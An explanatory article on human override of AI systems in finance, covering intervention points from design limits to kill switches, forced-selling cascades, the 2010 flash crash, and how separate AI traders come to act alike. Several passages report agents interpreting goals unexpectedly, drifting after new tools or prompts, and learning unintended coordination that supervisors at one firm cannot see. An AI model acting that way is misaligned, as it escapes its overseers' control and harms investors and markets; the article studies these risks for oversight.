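# Human override of AI in finance and the prevention of failures across firms

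## Financial AI and the ways people can intervene

Human override in finance is a person's decision to reverse, change or stop what an automated system is doing with money. Banks, brokers and investment funds have automated parts of their work for decades, and some now let AI systems trade, lend or make payments. People can step in at several points, from setting limits before a system goes live to making repairs after it goes wrong. How much this helps depends on the kind of system, how fast it acts, and how many other firms run something similar.

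### Four kinds of automated system

A fixed trading algorithm follows rules that a programmer wrote. It is most often used to split up a large order. For example, a pension fund that wants to sell a million shares can give the order to its broker's algorithm, which sells a few thousand at a time so that the sale does not push the price down. An engineer can usually identify the rule behind any order, and errors tend to come from the rules, the data or the settings that someone entered.

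In reinforcement learning, a system learns its own trading rule instead of following one written by a person. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. A bank can apply this to the same order-splitting problem. The reward might be the money that each sale raises, less a penalty for moving the price. Over many simulated trading days, the system learns how much to sell at each moment to maximise the expected total reward. Staff can inspect the reward and the system's behaviour, but they will find it much harder to say why it placed a particular order.

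A language model produces text using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. Analysts use these models to summarise company accounts or to classify news as good or bad for a share. No money moves until a person or another program acts on the output.

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as give advice. Developers commonly build one by connecting a language model to tools such as a market data feed or a broker's order system. The agent receives a goal (for example, "keep a fifth of this portfolio in cash"), plans some steps, uses the tools, checks the results and continues. Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. The article covers draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally.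 In its final guidance, the FSB warned that agents can interpret their goals in unexpected ways and that their behaviour can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm's earlier tests of an agent may therefore not reflect how it behaves now.

The four kinds mix in practice. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, and an agent that decides to sell may pass the order to a fixed algorithm for execution. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving from classical machine learning (statistical models that learn from data to predict or classify) towards generative systems and increasingly autonomous agents.

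### What makes a use high-stakes

The FSB's draft guidance suggested that firms require a person's consent for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set value. But a limit on the value of each transaction can miss the risk from many small payments made quickly. For example, an agent that makes 10,000 payments of £500 an hour moves £5 million an hour, yet no single payment would reach a threshold of £100,000. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, named pace as the main reason that agents bring new risks.

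Whether an action can be reversed matters as much. A bank that emails a customer the wrong balance can send a correction, but it may never recover an instant payment to a fraudster. If a lender takes a month to reverse a mistaken mortgage refusal, someone else may already have bought the house the applicant wanted.

The remaining test is how an action affects others, which is the test firms are least able to judge. A savings agent that moves one customer's deposit to a better-paying bank helps that customer. If a million customers use similar agents, a bank could lose a large part of its funding in an afternoon. An action that is low-stakes when one agent takes it can therefore be high-stakes when many do, even if the size and speed of each action stay the same.

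### One order from start to finish

People can intervene in financial AI through, in chronological order, design limits, human approval, human supervision, a kill switch, a market-wide halt and correction afterwards. A hypothetical example shows what each intervention can still change. A fund uses an AI agent to manage a portfolio of British shares. One morning the agent processes a news item about an accounting fraud at a retailer and proposes that the fund sell its entire holding in the company, 400,000 shares at £5 each, or £2 million.

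**Design limits.** Weeks earlier, the fund's staff decided which shares the agent may trade, how much it may sell in a day, and which orders need a person's approval. They also set pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that block orders that are too large, too far from the current price or too frequent before they reach the market. Had the agent tried to sell 4 million shares, a check would have rejected the order within a fraction of a second, but this order passes. This is the only stage at which people can think for as long as they like, but the limits cover only errors that someone foresaw.

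**Human approval.** A trader must approve any order above £1 million before the agent may act, an arrangement often called a human in the loop. The trader sees the proposal and the news item and can accept, shrink or refuse the order. Refusing it at this stage prevents the whole loss. However, the market moves while the agent waits for approval, and a firm with thousands of decisions an hour cannot have a person review each one. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that a human in the loop for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic", as CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reported. Bankers and insurers had told the Bank much the same at meetings in late 2025. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

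**Human supervision.** The trader glances at the headline and approves the order. An execution algorithm then splits it into 200 pieces of 2,000 shares and sends one every 30 seconds, which will take 100 minutes. The algorithm sends each piece without further approval, but the trader watches and can step in, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. After 52 pieces, the trader notices that the price is falling oddly fast, opens the article, and finds that the fraud happened at a different company with a similar name. Noticing, reading and deciding take four minutes, during which the algorithm sells eight more pieces. This delay is tolerable at the algorithm's current pace. If it had sent two pieces a second, it would have finished the order in 100 seconds, well before the trader reached the end of the article.

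The trader presses the **kill switch**, which immediately cancels the system's open orders and blocks new ones. Such switches may sit at the fund, its broker or the exchange. The algorithm has already sold 60 pieces, or 120,000 shares. The switch does not reverse those sales, and it leaves the fund with whatever it holds at that moment, in this case the other 280,000 shares.

**The market-wide halt.** Other funds' systems processed the same misleading item and are still selling. When the price has dropped by a set amount, the exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone, including investors whose systems are working properly. Nobody at the fund can make this decision. Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, but Breeden said the Bank was also considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

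**Correction afterwards.** Trading resumes, the company denies the story and the price recovers. If the fund sold its 120,000 shares at an average of £4.90 and buys them back at £5, the mistake costs it £12,000 plus fees. Exchanges can cancel trades at plainly erroneous prices, but £4.90 is too close to £5 to qualify, so the sales stand. Staff then work out why the agent confused the two companies and tighten its limits. They may also have to tell a regulator. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses.

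The later people intervene, the more damage has already been done. But people who intervene earlier have less information to judge by. The trader who approved the order, for example, had not seen the price fall.

*The Mills Review*, an independent review for the FCA of AI in retail finance, divides the human role differently, into five roles. FindKnowDo's *FCA Review Charts AI's Reshaping of UK Retail Financial Services* lists them as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver gives human approval in the sense above, and the observer provides human supervision. In the first three roles, the person still takes a direct part in the work, so the question of override hardly arises.

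### One firm's safety and the system's safety

Most of the controls in the example exist to protect the fund. They check whether an order is too big for the firm and whether the firm's agent has made a mistake. Regulators call protecting individual firms the microprudential aim. The macroprudential aim is to keep the financial system safe, which means that people can go on paying, borrowing, saving and trading even when some firms get into trouble. A market can fail to meet this aim even when every firm in it meets the microprudential one.

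Suppose that 40 funds hold the retailer's shares and each sells £2 million worth on the same news. No order breaches a limit, but together the funds are selling £80 million of a share that normally trades perhaps £20 million a day. Liquidity, the amount that investors can buy or sell without moving the price far, runs out. The falling price causes losses at firms that had not sold and forces some of them to sell too, which is called a cascade. This could happen even if the news were true. If the fraud were real, each fund's sale would be sensible, and a trader who could see her own fund's orders and the price, but not the other 39 funds' orders, would have no reason to use the kill switch.

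Regulators have begun to put this at the centre of their warnings about agents. The Mills Review argues that as AI moves from recommending to acting, risk shifts from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm. Breeden warns that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a stressed market. Members of a consultative group of industry experts convened by the Bank of England doubted that using different models would be enough to prevent this. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can lead to correlated failures (errors or losses at several firms at once, from a common cause) even where the underlying models differ. For example, agents built on different models can all make errors if they rely on the same supplier's faulty data.

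### How much autonomy firms grant now

The most detailed recent count for one country is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. It drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of these completed the full questionnaire, which asked detailed questions about agents. The shares below are of those 105 firms and come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

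| Level of autonomy | What the agent does | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommends; people decide and carry out | 80% |
| Bounded action | Acts within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run agents at several levels. They count firms, so a bank with a single bounded agent that files documents has the same weight as a bank with hundreds. The 2% share is about two of the 105 firms, too few to support any claim about how broad autonomy works in practice.

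What the agents do matters more than how many firms use them. DIGIT reports that productivity tools and coding assistants were the most common, and that 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any of the sensitive tasks: executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Large trading houses seem equally wary. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *Financial Times*. This caution applies to newer systems that would choose what to buy and sell, and does not mean that people approve most trades. Fixed algorithms have long placed orders without a person's consent to each one.

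Firms are less cautious about where their AI comes from. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with cloud and computing providers. The top three providers of access to AI models accounted for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary. It also reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for the systems they built, but only 24% for those they bought, and that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving a cloud supplier. These gaps make override harder, because a supervisor who does not know how a system works will struggle to tell a fault from an unusual but sound decision, and a firm that cannot replace a supplier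 will hesitate to switch its system off. Firms' checks were also strongest before launch. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, the routines most likely to catch an agent whose behaviour has drifted.

The firms described themselves, and the results cover only the participants, not the whole sector, as Legal 500 points out. The ten biggest users accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. Overall use of AI rose to 86% of respondents from the 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed, so part of the rise may come from the survey itself. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of financial respondents reported using agents, as Reuters noted, and more than half of those were still running pilots. This is lower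 than the earlier figure of 80%, probably largely because of differences in who answered and what each survey counted as an agent.

In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that monitors risks to UK financial stability, judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These are functions whose failure would disrupt the wider financial system. The committee's judgement is the best available statement on such use, and it fits the survey's low figures for trades and payments. But the committee warned that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even where every system does what its owner intended. It called for safeguards to develop as firms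 grant agents more authority. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) the Bank also pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions.

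## How one firm's automated decisions spread through a market

In the hypothetical example of 40 funds selling a retailer's shares, the price first falls because of how the funds interpret the news. Lenders and risk rules can then cause a cascade by forcing other firms to sell as the price drops.

### From one fund's loss to the next

Suppose a fund has £20 million from investors, borrows another £80 million and holds £100 million of shares. The lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least a fifth of the shares' value. Bad news then lowers the share price by 2%.

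1. The fund makes a loss. Its shares are now worth £98 million and it still owes £80 million, so its own money has shrunk to £18 million, or 18.4% of the total.
2. Because this is less than a fifth, the lender's system issues a margin call, a demand that the fund put in more cash or repay part of the loan.
3. The fund has no spare cash, so it sells. £18 million is a fifth of £90 million, which means that the fund must sell £8 million of shares, four times what it lost.
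4. Many of the buyers are market makers, firms that buy from anyone who wants to sell and try to sell on soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. Each will hold only so many shares. As they fill up, they offer lower prices or stop buying, and liquidity thins.
5. The price falls again, for everyone who holds the shares.
6. A second fund with similar shares and a similar loan makes a loss, and the same steps follow there.

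Some forced sales start without a lender. Many funds set their own limits on losses, and a program may start selling as soon as the fund breaches one. Small investors often give their brokers stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level.

A shortage of buyers can turn a large sale into a crash even without bad news. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in the *Journal of Finance*, summarises a model by Huang and Wang that explains why. Being ready to trade all day costs market makers money, so they take on too little risk to absorb a large, sudden excess of sell orders. When one arrives, they buy only after the price has fallen far enough to pay them for the extra risk.

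This can happen even when every system works correctly. The margin call protects the lender, the sale keeps the fund within its contract, and a market maker that stops buying avoids a loss it might not survive. Overriding any one of these systems could leave its firm worse off. If the fund's manager blocked the forced sale, for example, the lender could usually take the shares and sell them itself.

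In August 2007, many separately managed funds that picked shares with statistical models lost money because one or more large funds with similar holdings had to sell to cut their borrowing. The losses spread only through prices. Drawing on Khandani and Lo's study of the episode, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) point out in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that the funds had no formal connection with each other.

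Automation shortens each step. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) warn that AI's speed can amplify procyclicality (here, selling as prices fall and buying as they rise) and make a decline harder to stop. They rank speed fifth among eleven features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI, dependence on a few providers, the use of similar models, and excessive trust.

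### How large the fall becomes

A simple formula shows how much the feedback adds. Let s be the first fall in the price, and suppose that each fall leads to forced sales that lower the price by a further fraction k of that fall. The first fall of s then leads to a second of ks, the second leads to a third of k²s, and so on. If k is below 1, each fall is smaller than the last and the sum is finite:

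total fall = s + ks + k²s + k³s + … = s/(1 − k)

With s = 2% and k = 0.5, the falls are 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 4%. With k = 0.8, they are 2%, 1.6%, 1.28%, 1.02% and so on, which add up to 10%. The feedback doubles the effect of the bad news in the first case and multiplies it by five in the second.

| k | Total fall after a first fall of 2% | Rounds of forced sales until at least 90% of the fall has happened |
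|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 44 |

As k nears 1, the total fall grows without limit. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.55 adds less than half a percentage point to the total fall, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 20 points. If k is 1 or more, every fall causes another at least as large, and the selling ends only when the forced sellers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

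The time people have to intervene depends on the number of rounds and how long each one takes. With k at 0.8, they have ten trading days before most of the damage is done if each round takes a day, but only ten seconds if each round takes a second. In this formula, faster rounds do not make the total fall larger, but they leave people less time to change the outcome.

The value of k depends on how much firms must sell after a given fall and how far each sale moves the price. Suppose funds with loans like the one above hold £500 million of the shares between them. A 1% fall costs them £5 million, and because they must sell £4 of shares for each £1 lost, it forces them to sell £20 million. If it takes £40 million of selling to move the price by 1%, those sales lower it by another 0.5%, and k is 0.5. If market makers then become less willing to buy, so that £25 million of selling moves the price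 by 1%, k rises to 0.8, even though no fund has borrowed more.

The formula is only a guide because it holds k fixed. In a real crash, k tends to rise as market makers reach the limit of the shares they are willing to hold, and to fall when investors decide the shares are cheap and start buying.

### What an intervention has to change

After the first fall, an intervention can limit further falls only by lowering k. It can reduce forced selling, for example if lenders agree to wait for their money, or bring in buyers so that each sale moves the price less.

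One firm's kill switch does little to reduce the selling. If 40 funds of equal size do all the selling and one of them stops, k drops from 0.8 to 0.78 and the total fall shrinks from 10% to about 9.1%. If 20 of them stop, k drops to 0.4 and the total fall shrinks to about 3.3%. Most of the benefit requires many firms to stop together, which no supervisor at a single firm can arrange. If a market maker uses its kill switch, the market loses a buyer and k rises.

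Delay alone does not change k. Suppose an exchange stops trading for five minutes after the third fall and nobody acts during the pause. The funds still have to meet their margin calls and the market makers still hold as much as they can, so the fourth fall comes five minutes later and is just as large. A pause helps if investors use it to place buy orders, lenders use it to agree to wait, or funds use it to raise cash elsewhere.

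### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko and colleagues, several of whom had worked for the CFTC, later published an analysis of every trade in the market where the crash began. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the regulators drew on an early version of that analysis.

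That market was the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000. Traders could buy and sell it only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and no firm was required to keep buying when prices fell.

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group started a programme to sell 75,000 contracts | Human decision |
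| 2:32 to 2:45 | An algorithm sold about 35,000 of them | Automatic |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | Fast traders bought, then sold on | Largely automatic |
| 2:45:28 | CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds | Automatic |
| Around 2:45 | Many trading firms' systems paused after the large price moves | Automatic |
| Minutes after | Those firms chose whether to return, cut back or withdraw | Human decision |
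| 2:40 to 3:00 | Small investors' stop-loss orders sold shares at very low prices | Automatic, on earlier human instructions |
| After the close | Exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled the most extreme trades | Human decision |

The fund group used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market that day. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's position so far that year. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

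High volume often means that a market can absorb a large sale, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If back-and-forth trading then doubled the volume, it would aim to sell 3,600, even if no new long-term buyer had appeared. CNNMoney reported that the algorithm did feed more orders into the market as volume rose.

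The fund group's staff had more time to step in than anyone else. The programme had been running for nine minutes when the E-mini began its steepest fall, of about 3% in four minutes. A preset limit on the price at which the algorithm could sell would have slowed or stopped it without anyone having to notice the problem.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first to buy, but they could not take on much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active accounts of this kind never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and that slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

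They would have had to fill a far larger gap. Long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net by 2:45 and long-term buyers bought about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The sales were 13 times, and the purchases 10 times, those in the same minutes of the three previous days. On these figures, the programme accounted for less than half of the long-term selling.

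Other traders filled most of the 30,000-contract gap. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought E-mini contracts while selling shares or funds that track the index, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

Shortly before 2:45:28, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply. They were also trading heavily with each other. In about 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200, according to the CFTC and SEC. This kind of trading added to the volume that set the sell algorithm's pace. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. With so few buyers, even a modest sale could move the price a long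 way, so k in the formula was very high.

CME's safeguard, called Stop Logic, pauses trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would push the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, the range was 6 index points in either direction, roughly half a percent, and the pause lasted five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new price, as at the start of a trading day.

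Selling pressure eased during the five-second pause, and more buyers placed orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. FOW reported that the fund group's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. Because the largest seller had not stopped, the recovery depended on buyers coming back. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to assess a market, so programs presumably placed most of the new orders. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, but a single event cannot show whether the price would have turned without it.

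Many individual shares did not at first recover when futures did. Trading firms had set their systems to pause after unusually large price moves, so that staff could check whether the data were right and the risks acceptable. Many firms then cut back their trading, and some withdrew completely. Each decision was a sensible use of human judgement and protected the firm that made it, but together these decisions removed buyers from the market when buyers were most needed.

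Sell orders then met whatever bids remained. Some of these were stub quotes, placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at, and a few shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent each. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from small investors, including through stop-loss orders. Buyers returned once firms had checked their systems, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the crash and most shares were trading at normal prices.

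After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, cancelled these extreme trades. According to FOW, they let many others stand at badly depressed prices. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold shares at half their earlier price was left with the loss, because a 50% fall did not reach the 60% threshold for cancellation.

### The dispute over causes

Researchers disagree about what started the crash and what made it so deep. In the formula, the first disagreement is about s and the second is about k.

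The regulators' staff named the sell programme as the trigger, in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers. Nanex, a market data firm, objected that the fund group sent only offers that waited for a buyer, never orders that would trade at once. If so, the programme would have pushed the price down much less directly. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the programme's trades, found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. They also argued that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest fund tracking the same index may have broken down during the crash. If arbitrageurs could no longer rely on that link, some buyers in the futures market would have had reason to stop buying.

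In April 2015, US prosecutors charged another suspect in the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. They accused Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel so as to mislead other traders. On the day of the crash, his orders to sell E-minis came to about $200 million, and he replaced or changed them 19,000 times. That amount is small compared with the $4.1 billion programme, but such orders can do harm without being executed, because they discourage other people from buying. The CFTC judged him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

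The argument about k concerns the high-frequency traders, and the emphasis of the main study of them changed between versions. In an early draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made prices more volatile. In the May 2014 version, the researchers wrote that the traders had contributed to the crash by demanding immediacy, which means taking the available orders before slower traders could. Kirilenko and colleagues made a narrower claim in the 2017 article. They measured how traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three days before the crash, and tested whether the relationship changed on 6 May. They drew no conclusion about cause, because holdings and prices affect each other.

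From one second to the next, high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, both on the calmer days and when prices collapsed. Slower market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed in the crash.

Aldridge and Krawciw cite this study as evidence that automated systems can destabilise a market together even when each behaves exactly as designed. The fastest systems, which accounted for more than a quarter of all trading that day, did not change their behaviour. The slower market makers did, so Aldridge and Krawciw go a little too far in writing that intermediaries in general did not. A supervisor watching one of the fastest systems for unusual behaviour might well have seen nothing to override.

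## How separate AI systems come to act alike

In the flash crash, different firms' systems acted alike largely because they were all reacting to the same falling price. AI systems can also all buy or all sell before the price has moved. This may happen because they depend on the same model, supplier or data, or because they use different models but look for the same signals with the same goal. They may also learn from repeated trading to behave in a way that benefits them all, although nobody agreed to it or programmed it, which is known as unintended coordination. Few firms yet let AI agents trade by themselves, so most of the evidence comes from theory and simulations.

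### A shared model, supplier or data source

Suppose 100 funds each use an AI system to estimate what a share is worth, and every estimate is somewhat wrong. If the errors are unrelated, most cancel out, because funds that estimate too low sell to funds that estimate too high, and the price hardly moves. If the funds all use the same model, many will make the same error and sell together.

A formula shows how much of the error survives. Let v be the variance of one firm's error, which measures how widely the error varies. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. Let r be the correlation between any two firms' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For N firms:

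variance of the average error = v[r + (1 − r)/N]

The variance of the average across N firms is the sum of the firms' variances (Nv) and the covariances of every firm with every other firm (N(N − 1) terms of rv each), divided by N². This simplifies to v[r + (1 − r)/N]. As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same.

If a typical error at one firm is £1 a share, the average error of 100 firms is typically about 10p when the correlation between firms' errors (r) is 0, and 55p when r is 0.3. Raising the number of firms from 100 to 1,000 cuts the 10p to about 3p but takes less than a penny off the 55p.

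| Correlation r | Average error, 10 firms | 100 firms | 1,000 firms | Unrelated firms that would do as well as the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 3% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 55% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 78% | 77% | 2 |

The middle columns give the standard deviation of the firms' average error as a share of the standard deviation of a single firm's error. If the errors have a correlation of even 0.1, the average across 100 firms varies only slightly less than the average across nine firms with unrelated errors. A larger average error moves the price further at first, and forced selling can then amplify that move.

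These values of r are only illustrative, and a single value can mislead because two funds' errors may be almost unrelated for years and then become identical on the day a shared data feed misreports a company's profits. The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but only if their errors are independent.

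In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study extreme losses among agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many firms adapt to their own uses. In their mathematical model, the shared foundation sets a minimum on the average loss in the worst cases, and adding agents never brings the loss below it. They also show that agents that defer to each other more under stress can start to fail together without any common fault. Their numbers are illustrative, so they do not estimate how high the minimum is in practice.

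A shared error can be hard to find in tests. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026) reports an investment experiment in which irrelevant cues changed language models' recommendations even though their probability estimates stayed close to correct. A bank that tested only the estimates would have missed the error. If many banks' advice tools ran on one of these models, the same irrelevant detail in a news story could push all their customers in the same direction.

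A supervisor at one firm would see a recommendation with plausible reasons attached, but would not see that 99 other firms had received it too. If the others sold first, the falling price would even seem to confirm the recommendation. Changes at a vendor are just as hard to notice. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that when a vendor upgrades the model behind a trading signal, the strategy's returns can shift without setting off any alert, because the data feed, the model and the portfolio software all still work.

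### When copies of one model disagree

Sharing a model does not always lead to the same decision. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in May 2026, tested this with a simulated investment fund. Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them must decide at the same moment whether to redeem their share for £1 or stay. The strength of the fund's investments is a number θ (theta) between 0.4 and 1. If nobody redeems, each investor who stays receives £2 times θ. The fund must sell £1.25 of assets to pay out £1, so each redemption leaves less for the others. If W investors redeem, staying pays:

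2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

With θ at 0.6, an investor who stays receives £1.20 if everyone else stays, £1 if 20 others redeem and 79p if all 29 others redeem. Whatever the others do, an investor is better off redeeming when θ is below 0.5 and staying when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, each investor is better off doing what the others do, so a run can start even on a sound fund.

In one set of runs, the 30 investors were separate copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each copy received the same prompt, with the randomness setting at zero. They all made the right choice when θ was very low or very high, but in the middle range some redeemed and others stayed. Their arithmetic was sound, but in their written reasoning they made different assumptions about the other investors. Some stayed because they assumed that everyone would settle on the outcome that was best for all.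 Others redeemed because they treated the rest as equally likely to stay or redeem, or because they were guarding against the worst case. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to change its reasoning.

In the formula, r is close to 1 when a question has one defensible answer and lower when it has several. This only partly reassures the fund's managers, because they cannot tell in advance how many investors will leave.

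When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money from the prompt, more copies of the model assumed that the others would stay, and fewer redeemed. They suspect that financial language brings out a caution the model learned from training on human feedback. If they are right, a supplier that edits the standard instructions in an investment app could change the behavior of many customers' agents at once.

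Information also affected the copies' decisions. In another set of runs, each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. All 30 copies reasoned the same way, redeeming only if their reading fell below a threshold. In one run with θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings differed, not because they made different assumptions about each other. When the readings were very accurate, almost all the copies switched from redeeming to staying at the same value of θ.

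### Different systems with the same signals and goals

Firms can also end up with similar systems because each looks for the best one. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made this argument in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* Human traders differ partly because nobody can take in all the relevant information, so each attends to different things. AI systems could remove that limit. Once firms agree on the best way to set up a trading model, and the models can process all available data, investors will have little reason to fund alternatives. As more money follows one strategy, funds must borrow more to keep up their returns, which leaves them more exposed to forced sales. Hall called this an intuition and said AI traders might turn out to be as varied as human ones.

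Aldridge and Krawciw describe an AI version of the August 2007 fund losses, in which a fund's competitors train similar models on the same public news feed. The fund's risk then depends on decisions its staff cannot see. In their simulation of two agents crowding into the same trade, the risk that both suffer a large loss at the same time rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. Because the data were synthetic, the result illustrates how a firm might calculate such a risk but does not measure it in any real market.

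The ECB paper shows how separately trained systems can learn the same mistake. Besides language models, the researchers tested investors that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each investor kept its own estimates of the payoffs from redeeming and staying at each level of θ. It usually picked the action with the higher estimate and occasionally picked one at random. It then moved its estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Each training run lasted 500,000 episodes, with random choices becoming rarer, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The investors did not share a model and could not communicate, but they all learned by the same method, with the same reward and from the same fund.

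They ended up acting as one. All 30 redeemed when θ was below about 0.56, and all 30 stayed when it was above.

The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund paid £2 per share with probability θ and nothing otherwise, before any cost of redemptions. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change its behaviour. The language models hardly changed theirs, but the Q-learning investors redeemed together until θ reached roughly 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

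The cause was the order in which they learned. Suppose θ is 0.8 and an investor has correctly estimated that staying is worth £1.60. Each default pays nothing and cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it to £1.44, £1.30, £1.17, £1.05 and then 94p, which is less than the certain £1 from redeeming. Any five episodes have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all being defaults, but training is long enough for this to happen. The investor then redeems and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. Because a default affects everyone who stayed, the investors tend to become too pessimistic at the same time.

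Anand and colleagues found that raising the payoff in a default from nothing to 75p, with the average unchanged, stopped investors from redeeming when staying was clearly better. Slower learning only delayed the problem. In runs without default risk, giving investors different, inaccurate readings of θ kept them from all doing the same thing, although they still redeemed more than theory predicts.

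A supervisor reviewing one of these investors would find that its records supported its caution, since staying had sometimes led to a total loss and redeeming never had. The supervisor could detect the error by comparing the system's choices with a separate calculation of average payoffs. But correcting it at only one firm may leave that firm worse off. With θ at 0.7, staying is worth £1.40 if everyone stays but only 92p if the other 29 redeem. A supervisor who knew the fund was sound but expected the others to redeem would do better to let the system redeem too.

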